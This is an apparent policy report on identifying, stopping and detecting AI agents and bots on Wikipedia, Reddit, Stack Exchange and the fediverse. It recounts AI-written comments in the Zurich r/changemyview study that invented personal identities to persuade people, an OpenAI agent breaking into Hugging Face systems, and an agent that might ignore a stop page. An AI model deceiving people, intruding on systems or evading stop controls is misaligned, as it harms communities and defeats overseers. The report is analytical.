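| Delegation token | The user, who signs it | References to the other two tokens, the permissions granted, and when or how they end |

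Suppose an editor wants an agent to repair links in articles about Scottish bridges until Friday. The editor signs a delegation token for this task, and the agent presents it when it connects. Wikipedia's software checks the signatures and the expiry date, and refuses edits to any page other than those articles. The page history could show both the editor's username and the agent's identifier.

This would automate much of Wikipedia's rule for directed bots. It would verify who gave the instruction and make disclosure easy, but a token cannot show that the editor is competent. The permissions also need to be precise. South and colleagues advise against relying on a language model to interpret limits written in ordinary language, because the model may misread them or be tricked by an attacker. They suggest that a model translate the user's wishes into exact rules, such as a list of permitted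 pages, for the user to approve.

A dishonest operator could sign in with a throwaway email account. The tokens would then prove that the account authorised the agent, which reveals little about who owns the account. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, so the tokens also may not prove that an AI agent is at work. An operator could also skip the tokens and have the agent browse the site as a person would.

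Honest users would give up some privacy, because the login provider could track which sites their agents visit. Giving each site a different pseudonym for the same user would reduce the tracking. This would suit Wikipedia, which needs to recognise an operator over time but does not need to know what that person's agents do elsewhere.

Sites cannot yet rely on such tokens. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no widely deployed format carries a verifiable record of who delegated authority to whom. If developers use unmodified OAuth for agents, an agent either reuses its user's token, so that the two look identical to the site, or gets a key with overly broad permissions. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes that sites check every step in a chain of delegation between agents, so that no agent gets more authority than the one that delegated to it.

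### Signed web requests

Signed requests, usually called Web Bot Auth, have a narrower purpose. They let a site recognise the same automated visitor each time it returns. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the method in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It works roughly as follows:

1. The agent's provider creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a web address it controls.
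2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request and includes the web address. The signature also states when it expires.
3. The receiving site, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.
4. If the two match, the site knows that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the request. It can then allow, slow down or block that address.

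A valid signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether it is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. The draft also advises against tying a key to an individual, because sites could then track that person. Wikimedia could use a signature from an AI company's agent service to identify which company to contact, but not which customer gave the instruction. Ordinary editors would not see the company's name unless Wikimedia added it to page histories, because the signature is sent with the web request and is not part of the edit.

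The signature makes it much harder for others to impersonate the company, but it does little against an operator who wants to hide. Such an operator can abandon one web address and set up another, or send unsigned requests. Meunier and Major stress that an unsigned request is not evidence of anything, since most web traffic is unsigned. If someone steals a key, its owner can only remove it from the published list, and sites that have saved a copy of the list may accept the stolen key until they next refresh that copy.

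### Adoption by late 2026

Signed requests have progressed furthest of these proposals. CHEQ, which sells bot protection, reports that OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent, that Shopify announced request signing in May 2026, and that Google began signing in June. Google's signing is still experimental, according to the marketing firm TechWyse, and Google advises sites to keep using older checks such as network addresses. Akamai, which delivers and filters web traffic, verifies signatures for its customers and lets them allow, challenge, delay or block signed bots.

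Many agents still do not reliably identify themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Only seven published stable identifiers that sites could check. Products for businesses tended to leave disclosure to the customer. Some of this has probably changed, because several companies began signing requests in 2026.

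The broader identity systems are less mature. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considered it too early to tell whether these systems would be effective or practical at scale. None of the four communities appears to require AI agents to use instance IDs, delegation tokens or signed requests. For now, the communities rely mostly on account names and on operators coming forward.

### Whether developers should share the duty

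All of these proposals need help from the companies that make or host AI models, at least for agents that use their services. This raises the question of whether a developer should also answer for what an operator's agent does.

The best argument for involving developers is that they hold evidence nobody else has. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the people an agent harms can see what it did, while the company hosting its model can see which customer account paid for the model's work, but neither can connect the two alone. When an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but could not tell from the traffic that OpenAI was responsible. The two companies made the connection only when they combined their investigations.

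Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body place distinctive content where the agent will read it, then ask the hosting company to search its logs for that content. Once the company finds the account, it could warn the operator, restrict the agent or shut it down. Requiring just a few companies to do this would cover many agents, since Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents they examined relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Developers also decide when to replace a model, and one bad update could affect thousands of operators' agents at once.

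The best argument against sharing responsibility with the hosting company is that the operator made the decisions that matter to the community. The operator chose to send the agent to Wikipedia, wrote its instructions, and could have read the bot policy or asked for approval. The hosting company sees only what passes through its model. It may not know that a paragraph ended up in an encyclopedia, or that editors had agreed not to accept such paragraphs. Sharing responsibility could also weaken Wikipedia's rule, which works partly because it makes one person responsible. If two parties were responsible, each could blame the other while volunteers repaired the articles.

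A Canadian case supports this view. A tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for wrong information from the chatbot on its website. South and colleagues cite the case as a sign that companies may be liable for what their AI agents do. The airline had deployed the chatbot for its customers to use, much as an operator deploys an agent in a community.

Duties on developers would also not cover operators who run models on their own machines, and strict duties might push the worst operators to do the same. Searching customers' logs reduces their privacy, and a government could misuse the same procedure to identify someone whose agent had helped them write about a banned subject.

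These objections are good reasons not to make developers answer for every edit, but they are much weaker against a duty to accept reports, pass complaints to the customer, and suspend customers who ignore them. A developer can do all of this without judging Wikipedia's content rules or telling editors who the customer is. The main difficulty is deciding who may send a report. Chocron and colleagues have in mind bodies such as police forces and platforms' abuse teams. The Wikimedia Foundation and Reddit could probably qualify, but a volunteer who runs a fediverse instance for 40 people might not.

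Wikipedia has a modest precedent for sharing the work. Developers of semi-automated editing tools may decide who can use them, as with AutoWikiBrowser, a program for repetitive edits. Users must still get any bot approval they need and answer for their edits. An AI developer could similarly have its agent refuse to edit Wikipedia until the customer connects an account in good standing. The customer would remain responsible, but fewer people would send an agent to the site without knowing it has rules for bots.

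If a developer runs an agent itself, responsibility is not split between developer and operator. The Wikimedia Foundation believes that OpenAI operated the agents that edited its wikis in 2026. If so, OpenAI was the operator under English Wikipedia's existing policy for any of those edits made there, and it owed the community the same repairs and prompt replies as a hobbyist running a link-repair bot.

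## How a bot is stopped, blocked or retired

Most bot problems end when somebody tells the operator, who fixes the fault and repairs the damage. Communities also need ways to stop a bot whose operator is asleep, has left or refuses to act. Some measures pause a single task, while others permanently remove the bot's account or cut off the whole server that hosts it.

### From a message to a block on Wikipedia

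| Measure | Who can use it | When it takes effect | What it stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message to the operator | Anyone | When the operator acts on it | Whatever the operator agrees to stop |
| Stop button or control page | Anyone, unless the page is protected | When the bot next checks it | One task or the whole bot |
| Block | Any administrator | Immediately | All edits by the account, or edits to chosen pages |
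| Re-examination of the approval | Anyone can request it | After a public discussion | One task, or the way the bot does it |
| Removal of the bot flag | A bureaucrat | After re-examination or expiry | The bot's special status and looser limits |
| Expiry | Nobody has to complain | After two years without activity, plus a week's notice | All of the bot's approvals |

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, people who notice a problem should contact the operator first and not panic. If the bot is causing serious trouble, or the operator does not reply and the trouble continues, they should look for a stop button on the bot's user page. In one design, the bot checks a particular wiki page for permission to run, so an editor can stop it by changing a word there.

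Vandals can also press such a button. Administrators can protect the page so that only established editors can edit it, but then a newcomer whose edits the bot keeps undoing must find someone else to stop the bot.

A stop button can be more precise than a block because it can halt a single task. AnomieBOT had 69 tasks in 2019, and blocking its account over a fault in one would have stopped the other 68. Operators can also limit the disruption from a block by giving each task its own account.

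For an AI agent, the stop button should control the software that sends the edits. If the operator only instructs the model to check a page, the model may skip the check, or treat a change to the page as vandalism and keep editing. Reviewers could test the button during a trial by pressing it halfway through a job and counting the edits that follow.

If a bot has no stop button, or the matter is urgent, an editor can request a block at the administrators' noticeboard and must notify the operator. Administrators may block a bot that has no approval, does something outside its approval, breaks the bot policy, or edits while logged out or from the wrong account. Wikipedia's blocking policy describes blocks as a way to prevent damage, not to punish. Blocks can last for a set time or indefinitely, and can cover the whole site or only some pages. For example, an administrator could block a faulty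 bot from editing articles but let it continue to archive discussions.

The bot policy recommends an indefinite "soft block" for an account that seems to be running an unapproved bot. This stops the account but lets its operator edit from another one. It suits a hobbyist who did not know about the approval process and can now file a request, but it barely hinders someone who wants to keep running the bot.

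A blocked user can appeal on their own discussion page. According to Wikipedia's guide to appealing a block, an uninvolved administrator usually reviews the user's edits and the reason for the block. This takes hours or a few days, though a major dispute can last a week or more. An AI agent could write its own appeals, as one agent did when it protested its ban on its blog, and each appeal would take up an administrator's time even if no person had read it first. Administrators could reasonably require operators to appeal from their own accounts, since Wikipedia's bot policy already tells them not to use the bot's account to answer messages.

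### Withdrawing approval

A block stops a bot quickly but does not settle whether the community still wants its work. Editors can reopen that question at the bot noticeboard. The discussion may end with the bot losing a task or its flag, or keeping both under new conditions.

The Bot Approvals Group can withdraw its approval of a task, but complaints about the operator's conduct still go through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute process.

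Approvals expire when neither the bot nor its operator has edited for two years. The operator gets a week's notice and has to file a new request if they return later. The rule removes abandoned permissions that someone might otherwise revive after the site's needs had changed. It does not apply to a bot that keeps running after its operator leaves, because the bot's own edits count as activity. An AI agent on a paid server could therefore keep editing for years. Requiring operators to confirm each year that they still supervise their agents would fix this.

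### Betacommand and his bot

BetacommandBot tagged images that did not meet Wikipedia's rules on copyrighted material. Its runs affected thousands of images and drew a stream of angry complaints to its operator, Betacommand. In March 2008 the Arbitration Committee took up the dispute. In *Requests for arbitration/Betacommand 2/Proposed decision*, an arbitrator listed the complaints the committee might examine, including that the bot was hard to take out of service if it worked badly and that Betacommand himself judged any criticism of it. The arbitrator stressed that listing a complaint did not mean accepting it.

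Betacommand wrote that he treated 98% of the people who came to his discussion page respectfully and tended to snap only after a lot of abuse. Another editor, who had watched the page for some time, thought that fewer than a quarter of the comments got a civil reply. A third thought the work was poorly organised, because one person was handling every complaint about a huge job. He suggested splitting such jobs between accounts, with different people responsible for each.

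While the committee was still deciding Betacommand's case, one editor said another warning would be useless and predicted a further case. The committee then instructed Betacommand to stay civil and keep the bot within policy (The Signpost, *Arbitration report*, 2008). By July 2009 he had been banned, and the committee voted to let him back under strict conditions (seresin, *The Report on Lengthy Litigation*, 2009).

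Editors placed Betacommand under further restrictions, including a limit of four edits a minute, a fifth of the usual maximum for a bot, but these also failed. Lord Roem and Zhang (2012), in *Betacommand 3 closed, proposed decision in Civility enforcement, AUSC candidates announced*, reported that the committee found he had ignored the restrictions several times and still did not communicate properly with other editors. The committee voted ten to six to ban him from the site for at least a year.

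The six who disagreed had some reason to hesitate, because a site ban stops a person's useful work along with the harmful part. But milder measures had failed for four years, and each had relied on Betacommand to change his behavior. A restriction that the software enforced, such as removing his access to bulk-editing tools, would not have depended on his cooperation, though he could still have written his own tools.

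### Separating the operator from the bot

In a later case, *Arbitration/Requests/Case/Magioladitis 2* (2017), Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee punished an operator but not his bots. Magioladitis, an administrator, had asked for approval for his bot Yobot to convert links containing ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. While the request was pending, he began making the same changes from his own account with AutoWikiBrowser, apparently using the unapproved bot's code. Someone objected within two hours, but he carried on for more than two days. He paused when a second person objected, then started again six days later. Two other bots already had permission to do the work.

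Yobot received approval for the task on 22 July 2017, one day before the committee opened the case against its operator. In September the committee removed his administrator rights and barred him from using AutoWikiBrowser and from making automated edits from his own account, but his bots could continue their approved tasks. It lifted the AutoWikiBrowser ban in January 2020, with a year's probation.

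This separation works because the approval limits what the bot does. Editors had lost confidence in Magioladitis's judgement, but Yobot needed little of it once reviewers had checked the task. An agent with loose instructions depends on its operator's judgement every day, so an operator who has lost the community's trust should not keep one running on the same terms.

It is also hard to prove that someone has broken a ban on automation. In 2012 the committee barred Rich Farmbrough, another very prolific editor, from using any automation at all. The Signpost (2013) quotes the controversial wording, under which any edits that reasonably appeared automated would count as automated. Administrators then do not have to find out what software someone used, but a false accusation becomes hard to answer. Betacommand, who faced similar restrictions, later complained that he could have defended himself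 only with a camera over his shoulder. The same rule would help administrators deal with suspected AI agents, but it would also catch some people who merely work fast and steadily.

### Sanctions on Reddit and Stack Exchange

On Reddit, a subreddit's moderators can ban a bot temporarily or permanently, with immediate effect. If 50 subreddits want to block the same bot, the moderators of each may have to ban it separately.

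The company can suspend the account everywhere. It can also withdraw a program's API access, which stops every account that runs through that program, including those of users who did nothing wrong. Neither moderators nor members decide this. If an AI agent uses a browser instead of the API, the company has to find and suspend its accounts.

Stack Exchange members can vote answers down or flag them as spam, and enough flags delete a post without a moderator. Elected moderators can suspend an account for up to a year. During the suspension, the account cannot post or vote and its reputation shows as 1. An established member therefore loses a lot while suspended, but gets the points back afterwards.

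The company can revoke a program's API key. Individual users can also withdraw their permission for the program to act through their accounts, which stops it on their accounts without affecting anyone else. This helps only if those users object to what the program does in their names.

### Limiting, suspending and defederating

In the fediverse, moderators can limit an account, which hides its posts from people who do not follow it, or suspend it, which removes it from their instance. An account based on another instance can keep operating there and on every other instance that accepts it.

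These measures work as soon as someone applies them, but small instances rarely have a moderator on duty. According to chaos.social's *Automated spam moderation*, its moderators usually look at reports once or twice a day, and a wave of spam can bring hundreds of posts between checks. They wrote a script that suspends an outside account when enough people report it as spam and its posts match certain patterns, such as known phrases or repeated text. Reports from the instance's own members carry more weight. The script never acts on those members or anyone they follow, and it had run for months without a false positive.

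An AI agent that words every post differently would match fewer of the script's patterns. Moderators could let the script rely on reports alone, but then a group of agents could report an innocent stranger and get them suspended.

If accounts on another instance keep causing trouble and its administrator does nothing, an administrator can limit or defederate the whole instance. Suppose one member of a 400-member instance runs an agent that keeps giving strangers medical advice, and a larger instance defederates in response. The agent can no longer reach anyone on the larger instance, but neither can the other 399 members, most of whom have probably never heard of the agent. On Mastodon, defederating also removes the follows between the two instances, and they do not return if the administrators later resolve the dispute.

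Those members can move to another instance, and Mastodon transfers their followers automatically. Followers on the instance that cut them off do not transfer, because the notice of the move cannot reach that instance. Old posts do not transfer either.

Defederation works partly by putting pressure on uninvolved members, who may complain to their administrator or leave. This gives administrators a reason to control bots before others object. But these members neither ran the bot nor had a say in the decision, and a small instance suffers far more from losing contact with a large one than the large one does. Limiting the instance would do much less harm, since people could still see posts from the accounts they follow. A bot that runs as its own server has no uninvolved members, so administrators can cut it off without hesitation, though its operator can return under a new web address for a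 few dollars.

### What communities lose when bots disappear

Stopping a bot causes problems if people have come to rely on it. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, measured this for ClueBot NG, Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot. The bot went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days to weeks each time. Geiger and Halfaker used these outages as natural experiments to compare how Wikipedia handled bad edits with and without it.

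The time it took to undo such edits almost doubled during the outages. A significantly smaller share of the edits made in those periods was undone at first, but other people and programs on Wikipedia eventually dealt with them, as a much slower backup. If a page has 600 readers an hour, about 100 people see vandalism that stays up for ten minutes, compared with 50 if it stays up for five.

The design is persuasive because breakdowns, unlike deliberate shutdowns, do not usually happen in response to a change in vandalism. Four breakdowns also make it less likely that one unusual week produced the result. The design cannot show how editors would adapt to losing the bot permanently. They might recruit more patrollers, build a replacement, or become worn out by the extra work.

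Reddit's API charges coincided with a larger loss of bot activity, but the evidence that they caused it is weaker. Sun and colleagues found that bots' submissions rose sharply just before collapsing in July 2023, partly recovered, and then declined through 2024 and 2025. The new rules almost certainly contributed to the sudden drop. But the charges also provoked a protest in which some bots urged people to stop posting and voting, so part of the disruption may have come from the protest rather than the cost of access.

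The long decline is even harder to attribute to the charges, since the number of active bots was already falling. The figures also don't show how much people missed the bots. A thousand fewer jokes may not matter, while losing one bot that removes spam could give moderators hours of extra work. To measure that effect, a study like the one of ClueBot NG would have needed to track how long spam stayed up or how much more work moderators did by hand.

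Bots can also stop running because their server closes. This happened to the bots on botsin.space, a Mastodon server that opened in April 2017. In October 2024 its administrator announced the closure, explaining that a Mastodon upgrade had slowed the server badly and that only spending a lot on hardware would probably fix it. The administrator ended new sign-ups at once but gave existing operators until at least mid-December to move, and promised to keep old posts readable into March 2025. According to muffinlabs' *botsin.space postmortem* (2024), after posting stopped on 16 December, operators could still log in to move their accounts or request an archive.

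Many operators had trouble finding somewhere else to host their bots. Mastodon's *trunk tidbits october 2024* (2024) suggested another instance for bots, mastodon.bot, but noted that its software seemed out of date. In *new instance for bots* (2025), the operator of two bots that answer questions about internet routing and domain names described the search as surprisingly difficult. Many instances had stopped accepting new members or had an approval process that could be slow. kingsboroughlibtech's *Thanksgiving challenge, bots edition* describes a librarian with five bots on the server who hoped to rehouse three of them.

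The closure also encouraged people to run bots without a host. The newsletter Last Week in Fediverse reported that the developer Terence Eden had built a bot that needs only two files to run. This makes a hobbyist less dependent on one volunteer's budget, but it also means that when a shared bot server closes, some of its bots end up on servers where only the operator can suspend them.

### When a new account costs almost nothing

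A block can stop an account without stopping its operator. Suppose an operator needs two minutes to open an account and start an agent, and volunteers need half an hour to notice it, agree on a block and undo its edits. Ten accounts would then take the operator 20 minutes and the volunteers five hours. If the operator automates the sign-ups, the gap widens.

Revocation mainly deters operators who have a good reputation, a bot flag or a large following to lose. Blocking an undeclared agent on a new account prevents further bad edits from that account but is unlikely to deter the operator.

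Betacommand's case shows how hard it is to keep even a well-known person out. In a 2017 appeal on the Arbitration Committee's *Arbitration/Requests/Clarification and Amendment* page, he admitted that he had edited from two new accounts after his ban. One of them, Werieth, was very active in 2013 and 2014. An editor named Andy Dingley suspected that Werieth was Betacommand and refused to treat the account as acting in good faith, and an administrator blocked Dingley for this. Dingley stayed blocked for some time after administrators identified Werieth and blocked that account too. People could recognise Betacommand from his years of edits and familiar manner, but the operator of a new AI agent has no such history and can change the agent's style with one line of instructions.

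Some of Wikipedia's defences do not depend on the account. A ban applies to the person, so once editors link a new account to a banned operator, they can undo its edits without debating each one. The software can also temporarily block the network address that a blocked account has been using. Betacommand said he kept a separate account for reading the site to avoid triggering this address block. Soft blocks leave this feature off, and an agent that runs on rented servers can easily change its address.

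Communities can also limit what new accounts can do. A Wikipedia account must usually be four days old and have made ten edits before it can create an article directly, and many subreddits automatically remove posts from very new accounts. These rules stop an operator from replacing a blocked agent within minutes. But an operator can register 100 accounts and wait out the four days for all of them at once, and honest newcomers have to wait too.

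## Finding automated accounts that do not declare themselves

Labels, limits and blocks depend on somebody knowing that an account is automated. If the operator doesn't disclose this, members and the site's software have to detect it from the account's behavior. They can miss bots or mistake people for bots.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

In the subreddit r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there from accounts that looked like they belonged to ordinary members. The subreddit bans undisclosed AI, and the researchers did not ask its moderators or Reddit for permission.

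The researchers' anonymous summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), sets out the procedure:

1. Software selected new posts that a language model could answer without knowing about anything after 2023.
2. It assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the model saw only the post. In the personalised condition, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used a model they had trained further on comments that had won deltas.
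3. The models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model judged them in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked that the winning reply was not harmful, and a semi-automated account posted it.

The researchers argued that they had not technically broken the rule against bots, since a person reviewed every comment, according to a 404 Media report that Administrata reposted. Wikipedia's policy might also have classed the accounts as assisted editing, because a person approved each action. But members of a debate forum care who is arguing with them, even when a researcher has approved each comment.

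The same report gives totals of 34 accounts and 1,783 comments. An early article, Heise's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, mentioned only 13 accounts. Over four months, 1,783 comments is about 15 a day, or roughly one every two days from each of the 34 accounts, which is too slow for any limit on posting speed to have stopped them.

The comments were often personal. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 archived comments from 33 of the accounts and found that 43% of the comments claimed a personal, professional or social identity. They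 checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors.

### How persuasive the comments were

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478.

| Who wrote the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
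| Human members | 3% | 2–3% |

The gap between the AI and the average member is large, and the researchers report that it remained after they adjusted for how quickly each reply appeared. The gap between personalised and generic replies is well within the margin of error, so the experiment gives no good evidence that profiling people helped.

The comparison with people has a serious flaw, however. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that the models' instructions let them invent a persona and past experiences. He suggested that the study may only show that debaters who can make up a life story are more persuasive than those who stick to their own. Each AI reply had also been selected from 16 candidates before it was posted, while most people post their first attempt.

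Leaving out 55% of the posts is another weakness. If people tended to delete posts on which nobody had persuaded them, this would inflate the AI's success rate. It would inflate the human rate too, but only if the researchers also left deleted posts out of that calculation. A delta is a public courtesy as well as a report of a changed mind, and nobody followed up to see whether the change lasted.

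### How it came out

The researchers wrote to the subreddit's moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing their study. The moderators told members on 26 April, listed the accounts and complained to the university. According to Notebookcheck, the moderators said the researchers had switched from values-based arguments, which the university's ethics committee had approved, to personalised ones, which it had not.

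The university at first defended the project. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the university's reply to the moderators, in which it called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The university had given the principal investigator a formal warning.

Reddit banned the accounts. Ben Lee, the company's top lawyer, called the experiment immoral and illegal, and said Reddit was sending formal legal demands to the university and the researchers. The researchers then decided not to publish. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the ethics committee had given them non-binding advice beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules.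 Afterwards, the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with the affected communities.

404 Media also published the researchers' instructions to the model that profiled users. The researchers told the model that these users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about privacy. Neither the model nor its developer could easily have checked the claim of consent, so a developer's safeguards can do only so much when an operator lies.

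The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist, gave the usual answer in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She said that study participants provide a service, so researchers have to inform them of the risks, even low ones.

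The moderators pointed to a less intrusive study in which OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the subreddit's discussions, without posting anything. That method can compare arguments, but it cannot show whether members would notice AI accounts in a live thread, so the researchers had a reason to want a live test. However, they could have run one without invented stories of abuse, and they could have first asked the moderators, who had already helped more than a dozen research teams. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested a compromise in which researchers would ask members in advance whether they would accept this type of deception, without saying when it would happen.

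### What Reddit's filters caught

According to the researchers, members never suggested that AI might have written the comments. The researchers also told the subreddit that Reddit's spam filters eventually shadow-banned 21 of the 34 accounts (62%). Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) is therefore wrong that nobody caught the accounts, but right that they kept winning arguments for four months. The filters may have reacted to something other than AI, though, and the moderators learned of the experiment only from the researchers.

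Such figures are rare because calculating the share of undeclared accounts a site has caught requires a full list of them. Novaknown describes another case where such a list existed. In 2018 Reddit banned 944 accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts. Of the 282 that had earned any karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, routine moderation had already removed 145, or 51%. Many of those accounts were probably run by people posing as other people, so the two cases are not closely comparable, but in both a large share of the accounts escaped routine detection.

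Reddit said it had refined its automated tools in response to the Zurich experiment, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

### Reddit's human checks

When Reddit announced the [App] label on 25 March 2026, it also said it would ask some accounts to confirm that a person was behind them. Signs of automation, such as how fast an account posts, trigger a check. Huffman said checks would be rare and would not affect most users. PPC Land notes that the suspicious accounts may include agents that navigate the site without registering as apps.

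Reddit described three kinds of check:

- **Passkeys and device checks.** A passkey is a login credential stored on a phone, computer or security key. To use it, the person has to do something, such as touch a sensor or look at a camera. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, Reddit started with passkeys and Apple's Face ID, which work on the user's own device.
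- **Biometric proof from another company.** Reddit is considering services such as World ID, which scans a person's iris.
- **Government ID.** An outside company checks the document. Reddit calls this the least secure and least private option, and says that countries such as the United Kingdom and Australia require it.

According to Help Net Security, Huffman promised that no system would reveal a user's real identity to Reddit, or their username and activity to the company doing the check. The company Persona already checks IDs for Reddit, which keeps only the result and the user's date of birth, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passkeys. Reddit doesn't need a date of birth to confirm that somebody is human, but the laws behind these checks mostly concern age.

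If an account fails, Reddit may restrict it. Huffman did not describe the restrictions in detail.

Reddit also said it removed about 100,000 bot and spam accounts per day, often before anyone saw their posts. This rate was long-standing and did not result from the new checks. It is a poor measure of success because one operator who opens 1,000 accounts and loses them all adds 1,000 to the total, and the total leaves out accounts that Reddit never detects.

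Reddit appears to have published no figures on how many accounts it has checked since March, how many failed, or how many of those belonged to people. In July it did report that new spam filters built on language models were preventing an average of 23 million views of spam a day, according to PCWPlus' *A Reddit mesterséges intelligenciával veszi fel a harcot… a mesterséges intelligencia ellen* (2026). Part of the problem was marketing that brands post in the hope that chatbots will repeat it, according to *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle. A company's employee can post such an advertisement by hand, so checking that an account belongs to a person would not necessarily stop it.

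### Presence, uniqueness and authorship

People often talk about "proving you are human" as if it settled one question, but an account can make three separate claims:

- **Presence:** a person is there, or at least was when the site checked.
- **Uniqueness:** the account belongs to one particular person, so 20 accounts mean 20 people.
- **Authorship:** a person wrote the post.

The Zurich accounts could have passed a test of whether a person was present, since a researcher was responsible for each comment. They would have failed a test of whether each account belonged to a different person, because one small team ran 34 accounts, and a test of whether a person wrote the comments, because models wrote them all.

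| Check | Presence | Uniqueness | Authorship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passkey or Face ID | Probably | No | No |
| Iris-based proof of personhood | Yes, when the person enrols or responds | Yes, if each person can enrol only once | No |
| Government ID | Yes, if the document belongs to the person showing it | Only if the checker looks for repeat users | No |

Reddit acknowledges, in words quoted by Biometric Update, that a passkey offers "no proof of individuality" and shows only that a human probably did something. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told the TBPN podcast that the question was whether a human was using Reddit at that moment, "regardless of the tooling". Reddit therefore lets people post text that AI wrote for them, unless a subreddit forbids it.

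Communities rely on different claims about accounts for different purposes. Voting depends on each person having only one account, since the result is misleading if one person casts 20 votes. A support group for bereaved parents depends on people writing their own posts, or at least on the experiences being real. A declared weather bot makes none of these claims and does no harm.

Uniqueness is the hardest of the three to establish without learning who somebody is, and proof-of-personhood schemes try to do this. The Block's *Reddit weighs using eyeball-scanning tech created by World crypto project* explains that World turns an iris scan into a mark unique to the individual. In general, such a scheme compares a new person's mark with those of everyone already enrolled and, if it finds no match, gives them a credential. The person can then show a site that they hold a credential without giving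 their name. A well-designed scheme gives each site a different code, so that two sites cannot match their records of the same user.

Limiting each person to one account would also affect honest users. Many people keep one account for work and another for discussing a medical condition. A site could allow several accounts but count only one vote per person, though it would then have to keep track of which accounts belong to the same person.

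A login check cannot establish who writes an account's posts, because a person can pass it and then let an agent post for the rest of the day. The remaining evidence is the text itself, but software that tries to detect machine-written text also has problems.

### Why an accurate test can flag more people than bots

Checking only suspicious accounts spares most users, but it depends on how well the site identifies those accounts. A hypothetical site has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 10,000 are bots. Its test catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags only 1% of the people.

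| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bots | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| People | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 18,900 | 981,100 | 1,000,000 |

More than half of the flagged accounts belong to people. People outnumber bots by 99 to one, so the test flags more people than bots even though it catches most bots and wrongly flags only a small share of people.

Catching more bots would barely make the flags more reliable. If the test caught 99% of bots, it would flag 9,900 of them and the same 9,900 people, so only half the flags would be correct. Reducing the share of people wrongly flagged from 1% to 0.1% would help far more. The test would then flag 9,000 bots and only 990 people, so about nine in ten flags would be correct.

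A site that banned every flagged account in the original example would ban 9,900 people, because on a large site even a rare error, affecting one person in 100, affects many people. If the site instead sent them a quick check and 95% completed it, it would restrict 495. This reduction is the best argument for Reddit's approach, provided that the check is easy and restrictions can be reversed.

A second automated test would probably repeat some of the original test's mistakes. For example, both tests might flag someone who uses a script to help with a disability, every time. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, only 99 people would fail both, but with overlapping mistakes the actual number would probably be higher.

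### What moderators do by hand

Volunteer moderators handle many of the cases that the software misses or gets wrong. They can write AutoModerator rules, read members' reports and look through an account's history for signs that it isn't what it claims to be. They know much less about Reddit's own spam filter. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) explains that moderators can see when a teammate or AutoModerator removed something, but a removal by Reddit shows up only as "Auto", whether the filter or an employee was responsible. A moderator who thinks such a removal was a mistake therefore has little information to check it with.

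Reddit has also made account histories less useful by letting people hide them. According to PPC Land, moderators have complained that bot farms, operations running many fake accounts, took advantage of this. Reddit's automated systems can still see a hidden history, but moderators reading a profile may not. One moderator proposed that accounts be at least a year old before they can hide their posts, to make running a bot farm more expensive. People have good reasons to hide their histories, such as avoiding harassment, so the proposal would leave some newcomers exposed for a year.

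Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities, moderates r/AskHistorians, where members expect long answers from people who know the subject. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026) writes that her team used to spend its time judging members' expertise and now also has to judge whether they are human. Members increasingly accuse each other of being AI or using it, and they are often wrong. The accused are often real experts, and one was a famous historian who had taken part for years. The accusations fall disproportionately on people learning English and people with disabilities.

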